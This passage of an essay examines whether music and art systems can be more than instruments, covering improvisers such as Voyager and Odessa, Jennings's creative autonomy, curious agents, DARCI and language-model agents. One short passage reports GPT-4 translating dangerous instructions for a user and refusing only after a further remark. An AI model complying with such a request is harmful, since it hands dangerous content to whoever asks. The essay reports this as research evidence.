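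Neither the aeolian harp, which was a problem for arguments from unpredictability, nor a guitarist's echo pedal meets this criterion. The harp's input is the wind, and in a perfectly steady wind it would keep sounding much the same notes. The pedal's output depends on what happened a second ago, but the guitarist supplied all of that history, and if the guitarist repeats one phrase, the echoes soon repeat too.

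Music boxes and Eno's tape loops are harder cases for the criterion because they produce new notes while nobody touches them. But they can't follow a player at all, so continuing to play does not count as a refusal to follow. The criterion must therefore also require that the system responds to the player some of the time.

| Device | Does it respond to a player? | What happens when the input stays the same? |
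|---|---|---|
| Violin | Yes | A steady bow stroke gives a steady note |
| Music box | No | It continues its fixed tune |
| Score follower | Yes, in its timing | It has only the stored accompaniment to play |
| Cypher, with the tutorial settings | Yes | The same notes bring the same response |
| *Voyager* | Sometimes | It may start, ignore the player or change direction |

Some electronic keyboards have an arpeggiator, which plays the notes of a held chord one after another for as long as the player holds it. It responds to the player and also produces notes without further input, so it arguably meets the requirement about beginning material, but it never departs from the pattern the player selected. The same is true of Music Mouse when its cursor moves automatically. These cases blur the line between instruments and other systems, but *Voyager* is well beyond it.

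The program Odessa, designed by Adam Linson, shows how little machinery the criterion requires. Linson, Dobbyn and colleagues (2015), in *A Subsumption Agent for Collaborative Free Improvisation*, a paper that Lewis co-wrote, explain that it has no knowledge of scales or keys and learns nothing. It has three layers of behaviour:

1. Play generates a stream of notes when the program hears nobody.
2. Adapt takes over when someone plays, and bases the program's pitches, loudness and timing on theirs. It moves each pitch up or down a semitone or leaves it alone, at random.
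3. Diverge takes over when Adapt has run for too long. It can disregard the player, introduce silence or bring the piece to an end.

A timer, usually set to between 5 and 15 seconds, controls the change from Adapt to Diverge. The program picks a new length each time so that musicians can't anticipate the change. Linson wanted these changes to make musicians perceive intentions in the program, but perceiving them wouldn't mean that the program had any.

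Odessa fully meets the criterion because it begins, refuses and redirects. But a pianist who dropped the saxophonist's idea every ten seconds because a timer went off would not be showing musical judgement. Linson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They write that an expert improviser diverges for reasons of musical structure, drama or emotion, and that Odessa doesn't understand any of these.

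Some real software meets the criterion and ordinary instruments do not, but the criterion is less important than it first seems. It does make a practical difference to performers, because a violinist can practise a passage until it comes out nearly the same every night, while someone preparing to play with *Voyager* can only get ready for the kinds of things it might do. It also helps to explain what caused a change in the music, but it does not show that the system had any reason for the change or deserves credit for it.

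This comparison mostly does not apply to song generators. A person who types a request and waits for a song is not performing, so there is no ongoing playing for the software to follow or go against.

### Who takes the initiative in current systems

Kim and colleagues classed 60% of the live music agents they surveyed as reactive, meaning that the user starts and the system responds. Another 37% both responded and took the initiative, and only 3% were mainly proactive.

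The researchers began with 34 papers they considered central, which described 36 systems. They then searched conferences on AI, computer music and human–computer interaction, found 731 more candidates and kept 117. They also searched YouTube for phrases such as "AI jam session", looked at the first 20 results for each, and took 31 systems from the videos. They coded the resulting 184 systems on up to 31 dimensions. To check the coding, two people separately coded 19 systems and agreed about 90% of the time.

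They included only systems that were non-deterministic or learned from data, which is a questionable way to identify agents. If someone replaced *Voyager*'s random numbers with a fixed list, the program would no longer qualify, even though it could still ignore a trombonist's playing as often as before.

In 65% of the systems, people had implicit control, meaning the software used their ordinary playing as guidance. Some systems also offered explicit controls, such as a setting for how varied the output should be, and 4% gave users no control. Among the systems where the question applied, 73% adapted musical material, such as a melody or accompaniment, to the user. Only 21% let people steer high-level behaviour, such as how independently the system acted.

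These figures suggest that at most about 40% of the systems could satisfy the "begin" part of the criterion. They don't show how many meet the whole criterion, because the coders worked from papers and videos, and a system that only responds might still take a repeated phrase in a new direction. To find out, someone would have to run the systems with the player's part held fixed.

One of the systems is jam_bot, a real-time improviser from 2025 that its designers built with the keyboard player Jordan Rudess. Rudess and jam_bot can trade phrases, or one can lead while the other accompanies. The designers adapted its model to recordings of Rudess practising, because he wanted it to "feel like a version of myself".

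When jam_bot leads, it introduces melodies over Rudess's accompaniment. If Rudess repeated the same four chords, it could presumably keep inventing melodies he had not chosen, so it probably meets the "redirect" part of the criterion. The case that it can refuse is weaker. Rudess needed reliable ways to shape what the model generated and to coordinate changes of role, so the designers gave him cues. For example, he can press a root note in the lowest register to make the model rephrase what he has just played. This cue would be useless to him if jam_bot could ignore it.

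*Voyager* has no such cues. Linson and colleagues quote Lewis as saying it has no "built-in hierarchy of human leader / computer follower" and no veto buttons. *Voyager*, which dates from the 1980s, is therefore freer to ignore its partner than jam_bot, which is built on a modern generative model. Kim and colleagues expect live music agents to develop from reactive accompanists into proactive partners, and better models may well make that possible. But Lewis wanted a partner he could not overrule, and he built one with random numbers and a few dozen musical measurements. jam_bot's designers used cues because Rudess wanted a system he could rely on in front of an audience.

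## Judging by standards of one's own

*Voyager* can ignore a trombonist, but it cannot judge whether it has just played badly, so a sceptic can still call it an elaborate extension of Lewis's creativity. In *Developing Creativity* (2008), Kyle Jennings says the greatest rhetorical challenge for developers of creative AI is convincing people that their software does more than express its programmers' creativity.

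Jennings thinks it would be a mistake for developers to seal their programs off from the outside world, though they may want to because sceptics treat any contact between program and programmer as suspicious. People form their styles by making sense of other people's work and reactions, and nobody concludes from this that they have no style of their own. On this view, a program needs the ability to judge work by standards that it can also change. Jennings calls this creative autonomy.

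### The three criteria

A system has creative autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- **Autonomous evaluation:** it can evaluate how much it likes a work without asking anyone else.
- **Autonomous change:** it starts and guides changes to its standards, and nobody explicitly directs when and how.
- **Non-randomness:** its evaluations and its changes of standard are not purely random.

Autonomous evaluation requires a system to form its opinion of a work without consulting anyone, though it may collect and store opinions at other times. This rules out a program that plays every draft to its user and waits for approval. The requirement is otherwise easy to meet, because "liking" a work can mean no more than giving it a high score, and the standards can even come from the programmer. For example, a program that scores melodies by how many of their notes belong to C major would pass.

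Autonomous change is much harder. The C major program fails because its standard never changes. A program also fails if it relies on someone to tell it when to change its standards or when the new ones are good enough. It fails, too, if it only applies a fixed transformation to another person's standards. For example, a contrarian program that gives every song one minus the score a particular critic would give would disagree with the critic about almost everything, but the critic would still determine all of its opinions.

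Without the third condition, a program could pass by making its choices at random. Jennings still allows some randomness, for instance to settle a conflict between two standards or to try out small changes to them.

Creative autonomy differs from the autonomy that computer scientists usually ascribe to software agents. In the 1990s Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave a widely used account of agents as programs that control their own actions and can refuse requests. A program that had developed its own taste in melodies could have creative autonomy even if it could not refuse a request for a cheerful tune. A program that turned down half its requests would still lack creative autonomy if it judged its tunes by a rule that never changed.

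### How a program could form its own standards

Jennings sketched a mechanism for creative autonomy but did not build it. In the sketch, a creator program interacts with critics, who may be people, other programs or both. The program models each critic's standards to predict how that critic would score a work. It can also hold standards of its own, but it starts with none.

A critic may score a work, send back an altered version that it prefers, or explain its reasons. The creator uses each response to adjust its model of that critic. It forms its own opinion of a work by combining the critics' predicted scores, giving more weight to critics for whom it has a high "affinity". Affinities might at first favour critics who are nearby, similar or popular, and later grow for critics who praise the creator's work.

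At this stage the creator's opinions are only a blend of other people's. Its own standards come from what Jennings calls pride. The creator remembers its greatest successes, and its design prevents their average score from falling too far. It must also keep its models of the critics accurate. If a critic with a high affinity turns against the kind of work the creator remembers as a success, these two requirements conflict. The creator can resolve this by adding a standard of its own that keeps the old work's score up. Jennings compares the creator to a novice whose mentor praises one piece and later condemns a very similar one. The novice can accept that the first piece was never good, or decide that the mentor is wrong.

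The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose there are two critics, with affinities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the creator remembers a single melody. The critics score it 0.9 and 0.2, so the creator's score is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

The first critic then goes off melodies of this kind and would now give it only 0.3:

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.27

If the creator has to keep its remembered successes at 0.5 or above, it must supply the missing 0.23 from a standard of its own. For example, if the melody ends on an unresolved note, the creator might add 0.23 to the score of any melody that ends that way. If both critics would later give 0.4 to a new melody with an unresolved ending, the creator will give it 0.63, and may keep a melody that neither critic rates highly.

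A sceptic could point out that a programmer chose the floor of 0.5. With a floor of 0.4 the new rule would be worth 0.13, and with a floor of 0.25 there would be no new rule. The programmer also wrote the procedure that picks which feature of the melody to reward. Jennings could reply that nobody told the creator to favour unresolved endings, or when to start doing so. That satisfies the definition, but it probably wouldn't satisfy the sceptic, who was asking whose creativity the program expresses.

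Jennings describes two other ways for standards to develop. A creator that has to explain its opinions may lack the words to do so accurately. It might say that it scored a song highly because the song was slow, store this as a rule, and keep applying it after the critics have changed their opinions. Once a creator has standards of its own, it might also try to stay fairly close to several critics with high affinities, experimenting until it finds a position close enough to all of them.

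### Why one critic is not enough

Jennings thinks the system fails if the programmer is its only critic. Before pride has an effect, the system "parrots back" what it has learned of the programmer's standards. Pride does not help much, because the programmer could praise some melodies, condemn similar ones, see which new standards appeared, and repeat this until the system had standards the programmer liked. Even a programmer who never did this could not prove it. Jennings compares the standards of such a system to a reflection in a fun-house mirror.

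A single critic among many has less power. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the affinities add up to 1, as in the example, a critic can directly move the creator's score by at most that critic's affinity. The first critic could easily push the melody below the floor, but the second could only lower its score from 0.69 to 0.63, by changing their own score from 0.2 to 0. With a hundred equally weighted critics, none could move a score by more than 0.01. Jennings adds that several changes might cancel out, or build up until one more sets off a series of adjustments. In a society of such creators, styles might cluster and shift without anyone knowing who led the change.

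Jennings left this to be tested, along with the philosophical question of whether changing without direct manipulation is the same as autonomy. It probably is not. No single trader controls the price of a widely traded share, but traders together still determine it, with no contribution from the share itself. A hundred critics could likewise determine a program's standards just as completely as one. The result would be hard to predict, but that would not make the program autonomous, for the same reason that unpredictability did not make the wind harp autonomous.

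Jennings also concedes that the proposed creator changes its standards only in reaction to others' changes, whereas human creators can do so proactively. A deeper difficulty is that a system that changes its standards needs another standard to tell which changes are improvements. If it can change that one too, it needs a third, and so on. Jennings suggests that the ultimate standard emerges from interactions between creators. The regress also applies to people. No musician chose the tastes that guided their first revisions, so if having one's own standards required choosing all of them from scratch, nobody would have any.

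### Saunders's curious agents

Rob Saunders has spent more than two decades building programs that judge work by how new it is to them. Saunders's thesis, *Curious Design Agents and Artificial Creativity*, argues that systems gain "a level of autonomy" when they can recognise the novelty and usefulness of what they produce. Its agents are intrinsically motivated, meaning their rewards are calculated from their own experience rather than from success at an outside task.

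The latest version is in Motz, Verhoef and Saunders (2026), *A Training-Free Novelty Detection Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Social Creativity Simulations*. Between 50 and 250 agents make small abstract images, judge them, and send the best to other agents chosen at random. Each agent remembers up to 1,000 images it has made or received, and measures an image's novelty by comparing it with the 15 most similar ones in its memory. It then calculates its interest in the image:

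interest = *R* − 1.2 × *P*

*R* is a reward and *P* is a punishment. Both grow with novelty, but the punishment starts at a higher level of novelty, so interest rises up to a point and then falls. For an agent whose preferred novelty is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives an interest of about 0.80 at that level, 0.09 for a familiar image with a novelty of 0.1, and −0.09 for a strange one with a novelty of 0.9.

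The agents judge images differently. Agents that preferred less novelty sent out far more images than the others, but recipients accepted a smaller share of them. When an agent finds a received image more interesting than its own current one, it adopts and builds on that image. This comes close to the society of creators and critics that Jennings had in mind, and the agents clearly meet the criterion of autonomous evaluation.

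It is less clear whether the agents change their standards. An agent loses interest in an image after seeing many like it, so its verdict on the same image changes without anyone directing it. But its preferred level of novelty stays the same. Similarly, someone who always wants to try a new restaurant can keep changing where they eat without changing that preference. Motz and colleagues leave drifting preferences to future work.

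A defender could answer that Jennings allows standards to consist of stored examples, so an agent's standards change whenever its memory does. This reading is too broad, because it would also cover a music player whose shuffle mode avoids recently played songs. The player ranks songs by its own history, and nobody directs each change in the ranking. A better reading of autonomous change would require the system to revise how it weighs things, as the creator in the worked example did when it began to reward unresolved endings.

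Saunders has also built musical agents. *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction with Embodied Creative Systems* (Saunders, Chee and Gemeinboeck, 2013) describes small mobile robots called Curious Whispers that compose short tunes, judge their novelty and value, and play the interesting ones to one another. A robot that hears a tune it values closes a plastic hood over itself and rehearses a variation. People can join in with a three-button synthesizer, and a robot adopts any of their tunes that it finds interesting.

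The researchers watched six people play with the robots. Everyone began with one robot, usually for two to four minutes, and later met a group of three, either alone or in pairs. One participant worked out that the robots responded only to tunes of exactly eight notes. When this participant asked their partner for a robot, the partner refused, saying that the robots "have to go to you on their own". The robots would have kept exchanging tunes if everyone had left. The study is good evidence that people can teach such robots a tune without being able to command them. The researchers did not measure whether the robots' standards for tunes changed.

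For *Accomplice*, Saunders and the artist Petra Gemeinboeck put curious robots inside the walls of a gallery, each with a camera and a motorised punch. The robots learned which movements and punches led to new or unexpected images, and gradually broke the wall open. Saunders and Gemeinboeck write in *Accomplice* that this demonstrates "a simplistic level of a creative process", which seems about right. The robots developed their own expectations about the wall, but their designers gave them their curiosity. Whether that curiosity could still count as the robots' own goal is a separate question. *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) proposes a similar approach for societies of generative agents, replacing outside rewards with curiosity.

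### A bare minimum of creative autonomy

"Creative autonomy" can also mean something much less demanding. In *Creative Autonomy Through Salience and Multidominance in Interactive Music Systems*, Paolizzo and Johnson (2017) looked for the minimum an interactive music system needs to have it. They settled on the ability to generate new material that stays related to what the musician is doing. The system does not have to understand music, evaluate its output or change any standards.

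Their example is Video Interactive VST Orchestra, or VIVO, which processes the sound of an instrument while a camera watches the player. A later account, *Creative Autonomy in a Simple Interactive Music System*, explains how it works:

1. VIVO measures movement by counting the pixels that change from one video frame to the next, and uses this number to adjust the active sound effects.
2. It tracks how much the amount of movement varies, and compares this with a threshold that adapts to recent values.
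3. When the variation exceeds the threshold, VIVO switches on the effect with the most "energy" and switches off the one with the least. Effects lose energy as they are used, so the system favours those it has used least.

To evaluate VIVO, Paolizzo and Johnson analysed an excerpt from one free improvisation with a trombonist. They transcribed the recording with software, corrected the score by hand and marked the points where the threshold was crossed. The trombonist set off a change of effects, listened, shaped the next phrase in response and set off another change. The researchers take this as evidence that the musician recognised the system's autonomy and that VIVO acted both as an instrument and as an autonomous player.

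The excerpt does suggest that the trombonist was listening and responding, but this is weak evidence of autonomy in VIVO, since a guitarist also listens and responds to an echo pedal. The researchers interpreted a single performance with their own system and did not compare it with anything else, not even a version that switched effects at fixed intervals. They also acknowledge that VIVO's contributions depend on the musician's playing. VIVO fails the first of Kyle Jennings's criteria because it never judges whether the music is any good. It favors little-used effects much as the shuffle mode favors songs it has not played lately.

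### Taking on responsibilities

Colton and Wiggins's definition of computational creativity requires software to take on "particular responsibilities", which are closer to Jennings's criteria. A program might develop or apply measures of how good its work is, invent new ways of producing material, or supply motivations and commentaries for what it makes.

In one experiment, a painting program arranged hundreds of rectangles into scenes resembling the Manhattan skyline. At first a person wrote the function that scored the scenes. The researchers then gave the concepts behind that function to HR, a program that invents mathematical ideas, and used it to generate ten new scoring functions. The painting program evolved a scene to suit each one. One function gave higher scores to scenes with more buildings in the centre, and the program satisfied it by stacking buildings on top of one another,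 which nobody had planned.

HR had taken over some of the work of setting standards, even though the researchers had assigned it that work, so the software was doing more than Photoshop does. But the researchers decided when HR should invent new functions and what it should build them from. The software could not decide that its old function was no longer good enough, so it lacked autonomous change.

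Colin Johnson (2014) doubts that responsibility can separate creative systems from tools at all. *Is it Time for Computational Creativity to Grow Up* lists several things that share responsibility for a human artist's work, including the artist's actions, motivation and background knowledge, the context, and the materials. People usually credit the artist's actions because the work would not exist without them, but it would not exist without the other things either.

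One of Johnson's examples is LIES, an electronic system by Dario Sanfilippo that makes sound from feedback loops. The performer adjusts its filters, sometimes steering the sound, sometimes failing to, and sometimes letting it develop. LIES produces all the sounds, but Johnson notes that a piano does too. The performer needs LIES to make the work, but someone drawing also needs a pencil. Johnson still thinks LIES plays a stronger creative role than a piano or a pencil, perhaps because the performer sometimes reacts to it as much as they try to shape it.

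Johnson therefore suggests defining the field's systems as those "playing a role in an interactive system" that produces apparently creative behaviour. This definition would include many useful programs that work only as parts of something larger. It would also include a digital piano, which is a computational system and plays an important role whenever someone improvises on it. That may be fine for a research field, but it provides no way to distinguish a creative system from an instrument.

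The criticism works well against the idea that a thing is responsible for a work because the work depended on it, but less well against a list of particular tasks. The pencil was necessary for the drawing, but it did not compare two drafts and reject one. We can often find out who or what did, even when overall responsibility is spread widely. Jennings's criteria have the advantage of focusing on one such task, judging the work, and on who controls the standards for it.

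### Four cases

| System | Does it judge without asking? | Are its judgements more than random? | Does it direct changes to its standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | No | It makes none | No |
| Song generator with fixed weights | Arguably | Yes, if it judges at all | No |
| System trained on one user's ratings | Yes, once trained | Yes | No, the user does |
| AI agent that revises its own notes | Yes | Mostly | Possibly |

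A violin's sound may change over the years, but the violin never evaluates anything. It is the clearest case, but other traditional instruments don't evaluate anything either.

Training sets a song generator's weights, the numbers that make some continuations of a song more probable than others. One could loosely call this a preference. Some generators might also score several drafts and discard the worst. But if the weights and scoring method are fixed, the generator's standards stay the same no matter how many people use it. The standards change when the company trains a new model, and the company decides when to do that and whether the result is good enough to release.

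Lacking creative autonomy does not make the generator an instrument. An apprentice songwriter who has learned to judge every song exactly as their teacher would, and never questions the teacher's taste, also lacks creative autonomy but is not an instrument. Creative autonomy might be enough to make a system more than an instrument, but it is not necessary.

A system trained on one user's ratings is an example of Jennings's single-critic case. It can predict whether the user will like a new song and choose between drafts without consulting the user. Its judgments will differ from the user's where its predictions are wrong, but they are still an imperfect copy of the user's taste. The user also decides when to give more ratings and when the system has learned enough.

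An AI agent that revises its own notes is the most promising of the four. Suppose an agent writes songs and keeps a file on what makes a good chorus. It reads the file before judging each draft and edits it when it concludes that its old advice has led to dull songs. It judges without asking anyone and gives reasons for its changes, though these may not be accurate. If its user told it to rewrite the file after every tenth song, the user would be directing when the file changed. If the agent decides for itself when to edit the file, it comes close to meeting all three criteria.

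One objection is that the underlying language model stays the same and determines which edits look like improvements. This is the same regress as before, and it applies to people too, since a songwriter's temperament and upbringing also influence which changes of taste seem like progress to them.

Researchers could test such an agent by having it score twenty songs, leaving it to write music for a month without any advice on taste, and then having it score the same songs again. An identical copy with a locked file would show how much the scores vary even when the file can't change. The researchers would also need to read the file and the agent's instructions, because a programmer could have scheduled every change in advance. Bown and Martin (2012), in *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems*, similarly conclude that autonomy is better measured with knowledge of a system's internal workings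 than from its behaviour alone.

The agent might pass this test and still be very easy to manipulate. Developers generally build AI agents to follow instructions, so if a user told the agent that slow choruses are best, it would probably add this to its file and judge by it. A human songwriter might also accept a commission for a slow chorus, but would not usually start to prefer slow choruses as a result.

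## Having goals of one's own

An AI agent that edits its own advice on choruses might come close to setting its own standards, but someone could still ask why it writes songs at all. In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) imagined people questioning a creative system that could discuss its work without limit but had to tell the truth. They doubted that any existing system could answer such a question without referring to its designer's goals.

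Their example is The Painting Fool, Colton's long-running project to build software that people will take seriously as an artist. At one exhibition, it painted portraits in a mood derived from newspaper articles. If a visitor asked why a portrait looked the way it did, the program could accurately cite the article it had read. But it was reading the newspaper because its programmer wanted to give it an interesting backstory, so that it would appear more creative. The full explanation of the portrait therefore leads back to the programmer's goal.

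Colton and another researcher, Cook, later devised a way for programs to invent consistent preferences. The Painting Fool could then explain a portrait's tone by citing its preference for certain colours. But if the visitor asked why it had invented those preferences, the answer would again lead back to the programmer.

Musical systems have the same difficulty. Shimon, a marimba-playing robot, improvises with a human pianist. Its designers hard-coded its goals, and Guckelsberger and colleagues report that it stops working properly when the pianist departs from the expected kinds of interaction. The Curious Whispers robots seem more promising, since their own experience determines which tunes interest them. But it is unclear what a robot gains by hearing tunes that are neither too familiar nor too strange, rather than sitting in a dark room.

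People also run out of reasons for what they make. A composer might explain that she wrote a lament because a friend she loved had died, and then have little to add. Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that people get many of their values from others, but they think programs differ because *all* of a program's values come from others. To find a goal that belongs to the system itself, they turn to biology.

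### Goals that come from staying alive

A stone can go on existing without doing anything, but a living cell cannot. Guckelsberger and colleagues build on this contrast, using a framework by the researchers Froese and Ziemke. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A living thing continually produces and maintains itself. This is constitutive autonomy.
2. It could fail to do so at any time, so some events are good or bad for it, regardless of what anyone else values.
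3. Survival and destruction alone are too crude a guide to action. The system must also detect that it is getting closer to destruction and act to move away from it. This is adaptivity.
4. A system that does all this has a goal of its own, its continued existence, and can value other things according to how they affect that goal.

This gives the "why?" question a final answer. A cell takes in sugar because it needs energy, and it needs energy to go on existing. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, likewise observes that mentioning a basic desire such as survival usually ends a series of "why?" questions, because nobody is expected to have a further reason for wanting to live.

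Guckelsberger and colleagues argue that two forms of creativity follow. A system has *autopoietic* creativity, from the Greek for "self-making", if it actively changes its own structure in order to keep existing. In perfectly calm surroundings it might repeat the same few changes forever, so this form need not involve much novelty. A system has *adaptive* creativity if it protects itself by responding to a new threat, or to a familiar threat in a new way. Its behaviour is then both new and valuable to the system. They conclude that creativity can be found in any living being.

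Bacteria have goals of their own in the sense that they act to keep themselves alive. A bacterium that has only ever fed on glucose can, when the glucose runs out, start making the enzymes it needs to digest lactose. This response is new for that bacterium and keeps it alive. Ordinary software doesn't have goals in this sense, because nothing it does keeps it in existence. A song generator will keep running for as long as the company pays for the electricity, even if the choruses it produces are dull.

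Guckelsberger and colleagues regard this as a discovery about creativity, not a problem for their view. They argue that people easily overlook creativity in beings with very different bodies and needs. They are also right that no designer gave the bacterium its goal. Natural selection explains why bacteria behave in ways that keep them alive, but it had no purposes to pass on.

But the bacterium's creativity is very limited. It makes the enzymes using genes that its ancestors also used, so the response is new only to that individual bacterium. The account also fits human musicians poorly. A composer who ruins her health to finish a symphony is acting against her own survival, yet the symphony is clearly her own goal. Guckelsberger and colleagues hypothesise that more complex creativity grows out of the struggle to survive, but they describe the gap between their minimal agents and people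 as one of the biggest challenges for their approach.

The bacterium is therefore a good reason to accept that staying alive is one way of having a goal of one's own, but not that it is the only way. Slides from a university course that Guckelsberger later helped teach call the 2017 view an "extreme position" (Kantosalo, Guckelsberger and Takala, 2021, *Creative Autonomy*).

The conditions do not rule out machines in principle. One proposal is to build agents that maximise their "empowerment", which is roughly how much their actions can affect what they later sense. In simulations, such agents adapt to their surroundings. A marimba robot built this way might learn to protect its arms and battery, but that would not explain why it played one note rather than another.

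### Goals that explain behaviour

Functional accounts identify a system's goals by what it does, regardless of what it is made of or where its goals came from. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. One can work out what happens in its circuits (the *physical stance*) or follow its program (the *design stance*). Neither is feasible for an opponent during a game, who instead takes the *intentional stance*, assuming that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then working out its best move.

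In 1971 Dennett left open whether such a computer really had beliefs and desires. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. One could also describe the lectern in his lecture hall as wanting to stay where it was, but Dennett didn't count it as a believer because that description adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put.

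Saying that a violin wants to sound an A whenever someone bows the A string doesn't help us predict anything new, because we already know how strings behave. A user who asks a song generator for a sad waltz, however, cannot practically predict the result from the software's weights. Supposing that the software is trying to supply a sad waltz does help, because the user can then predict three beats in a bar, a slow tempo and probably a minor key.

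The strategy works less well on *Voyager*, because assuming the program wants something does little to predict when its random numbers will make it change direction. On Dennett's account, then, there is more reason to attribute goals to a song generator that follows instructions than to an improviser that ignores its partner.

Adam Linson, the designer of Odessa, thinks the intentional stance misses something important about art. In *Machine art or machine artists?*, Linson considers an improviser choosing between two equally valid notes. Assuming that the player is rational doesn't help explain the choice, which Linson thinks expresses the player's life. This is a good objection to the stance as a theory of artistic expression, but a weaker one to the stance as a theory of goals, because both notes could serve the same goal.

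### A test for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a more exact functional account. In the simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome *o* by an action *a* if another action *a′* would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause *o* too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

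Suppose an accompaniment program can play either a soft chord or a busy pattern behind a singer. It gives itself 1 point if the singer is audible and 0.2 points for playing something busy. The pattern would drown out the singer, so the program plays the chord. The chord also makes an amplifier's hum audible, but that doesn't affect the score.

| Situation | Score for soft chord | Score for busy pattern |
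|---|---|---|
| As things are | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| The singer is audible either way | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The hum is audible either way | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If the singer were guaranteed to be audible anyway, the program would have no reason to play softly, so it intended to make the singer audible. It would still play softly if the hum were guaranteed to be audible, so the hum was a side effect. If the program first had to turn down a drum machine, it would intend that too, as a means to the same end. Fuller versions of the definition cover agents that act for several reasons at once and situations that involve chance.

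Observers can apply a version of this test without seeing the scores. A sound engineer could turn up the singer's microphone and check whether the program returns to the busy pattern. Ward and colleagues tried the approach on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. If the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it hinted at monkeys first.

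The test sometimes gives strange results. GPT-4 translated a set of dangerous instructions for one user, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to carry them out. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text because it intended the user to learn its contents. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look more suspicious.

Some instruments pass the behavioural test, which is a bigger problem for the claim that goals separate creative systems from instruments. Certain electric guitars have motors that turn the tuning pegs until each string reaches the right pitch. If a string is already in tune, the motor does nothing. By the behavioural test, the guitar counts as intending its strings to be in tune. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better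 the more the system resembles a rational agent.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a way to narrow the range of things that count as having goals. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many things it senses. These cases are united by the animal's wanting food, and no single chemical explanation covers all of them and nothing else. A guitar's behaviour has a simple mechanical explanation that covers every case, so talk of its goals adds little. There would be more reason to attribute a goal to a system that could make a singer audible by playing softly, moving to a higher register or asking the drummer to stop. But somebody might still have given it that goal.

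### DARCI and the communication of ideas

Dan Ventura, a computer scientist who builds creative systems, thinks software can already have intentions and some autonomy. In *Mere Generation* (2016), he calls a system intentional if its output results from its having a goal. A program that strings together random words does not qualify. He thinks intention first becomes explicit when a program scores its own drafts and rejects the poor ones, as a musician might listen to her composition after writing it.

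Ventura (2019), in *Autonomous Intentionality in Computationally Creative Systems*, adds that a good way to show intention is to communicate an idea that the audience then understands. His main example is DARCI, short for Digital ARtist Communicating Intention, which makes pictures. Norton, Heath and Ventura (2011), in *An Artistic Dialogue with the Artificial*, explain how an early version worked:

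1. Visitors to a website labelled images with adjectives such as "happy", and marked adjectives that did not fit.
2. DARCI used these labels to train neural networks that judge how well each adjective fits an image, based on its light, colour, texture and shape.
3. Given a photograph and an adjective, DARCI tried random combinations of image filters and used the networks to score the results.
4. It discarded the worst combinations, altered and recombined the best, and repeated this many times before producing its final picture.

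A later version could start from a single word. For "war", it would find related nouns such as "soldier" and "battle", assemble simple icons of them into a picture, and apply a style that suits related adjectives such as "violent". Ventura suggests that a similar system could compose a sad song, or make a sad picture in response to one.

This is clearly a goal in the functional sense. Ventura's case for autonomy relies on other abilities, which he treats as substitutes for a property that is hard to define. DARCI can illustrate words it has never seen examples of by using what it has learned about words with similar meanings. It can also use other pictures as inspiration. For example, it labelled the *Mona Lisa* gloomy and dreamy, connected it with a stored picture of a poncho, and made a new image that it titled *Overdress*. It could then explain these steps in simple language.

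A system might also change what it aims for. Ventura gives a scoring function of roughly this form:

score = Σ *wᵢ* × *match*(*tᵢ*, *fᵢ*)

Each *fᵢ* is a feature of the picture, such as its redness or roughness, *tᵢ* is the desired value of that feature, and *wᵢ* is its importance. The system would change the style it aimed for by changing the targets and weights. But it would need another way to judge which changes were good, which leads to the same regress as Jennings's account of changing standards.

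DARCI's choices can be traced back only slightly further than The Painting Fool's before they lead to other people's decisions. It made *Overdress* gloomy because its networks had learned to associate the *Mona Lisa* with gloominess from the labels people had given to other images. Many of its values therefore still came from other people, though these included the public as well as its designers. Someone also decided that it should communicate ideas.

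Ventura ends by arguing that it is possible to build systems that resist attempts to prove they lack intentionality and autonomy. This is a much weaker claim than that they have these properties, because a system could lack them even if attempts to prove it fail.

### How AI agents work

AI agents can handle a far greater range of tasks than DARCI. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (April 2026), Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi explain that each agent is built around a language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

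An agent runs this model in a loop:

1. The model receives the user's request, the latest observation and a summary of earlier steps, sometimes with relevant material from a stored memory.
2. It writes some reasoning about what to do next, followed by an action, usually a short piece of code that calls a tool.
3. The surrounding program runs the code and returns the result to the model as a new observation.
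4. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer and no further action.

A user might ask an agent for a two-minute string quartet. The agent writes a draft and runs a program that checks whether the instruments can play it. The program flags a note in bar 12 that is too low for the viola. The agent moves the note to the cello, runs the check again and returns the score. The user never mentioned the viola's range, and the developer may not have planned this sequence of steps.

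Franceschelli and Musolesi call creativity in the product *functionalist*, and creativity in the process and its personal and social side *ontological*. They think agents have made progress towards ontological creativity, because agents can evaluate their drafts and respond to their surroundings. But they identify three things that agents still lack:

- **Intrinsic motivation:** agents work on requests from outside and not because a task interests them.
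- **Continual learning:** an agent may save notes or tools, but the same unchanged model reads them next time.
- **Intentionality:** the final answer comes from a probabilistic model in an automatic loop, and not from an intentional and personal process.

In support of the last point, Franceschelli and Musolesi write that an agent can choose its next action but cannot refuse to generate a response. This is true only in the narrow sense that the model has to produce some text. The text can be a refusal, as it was when GPT-4 declined to translate the dangerous instructions. Franceschelli and Musolesi ultimately connect all three gaps to a lack of consciousness. Consciousness also features in some versions of the intentional agency condition, the claim that nothing can be creative without intentional agency.

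### Transformational creativity

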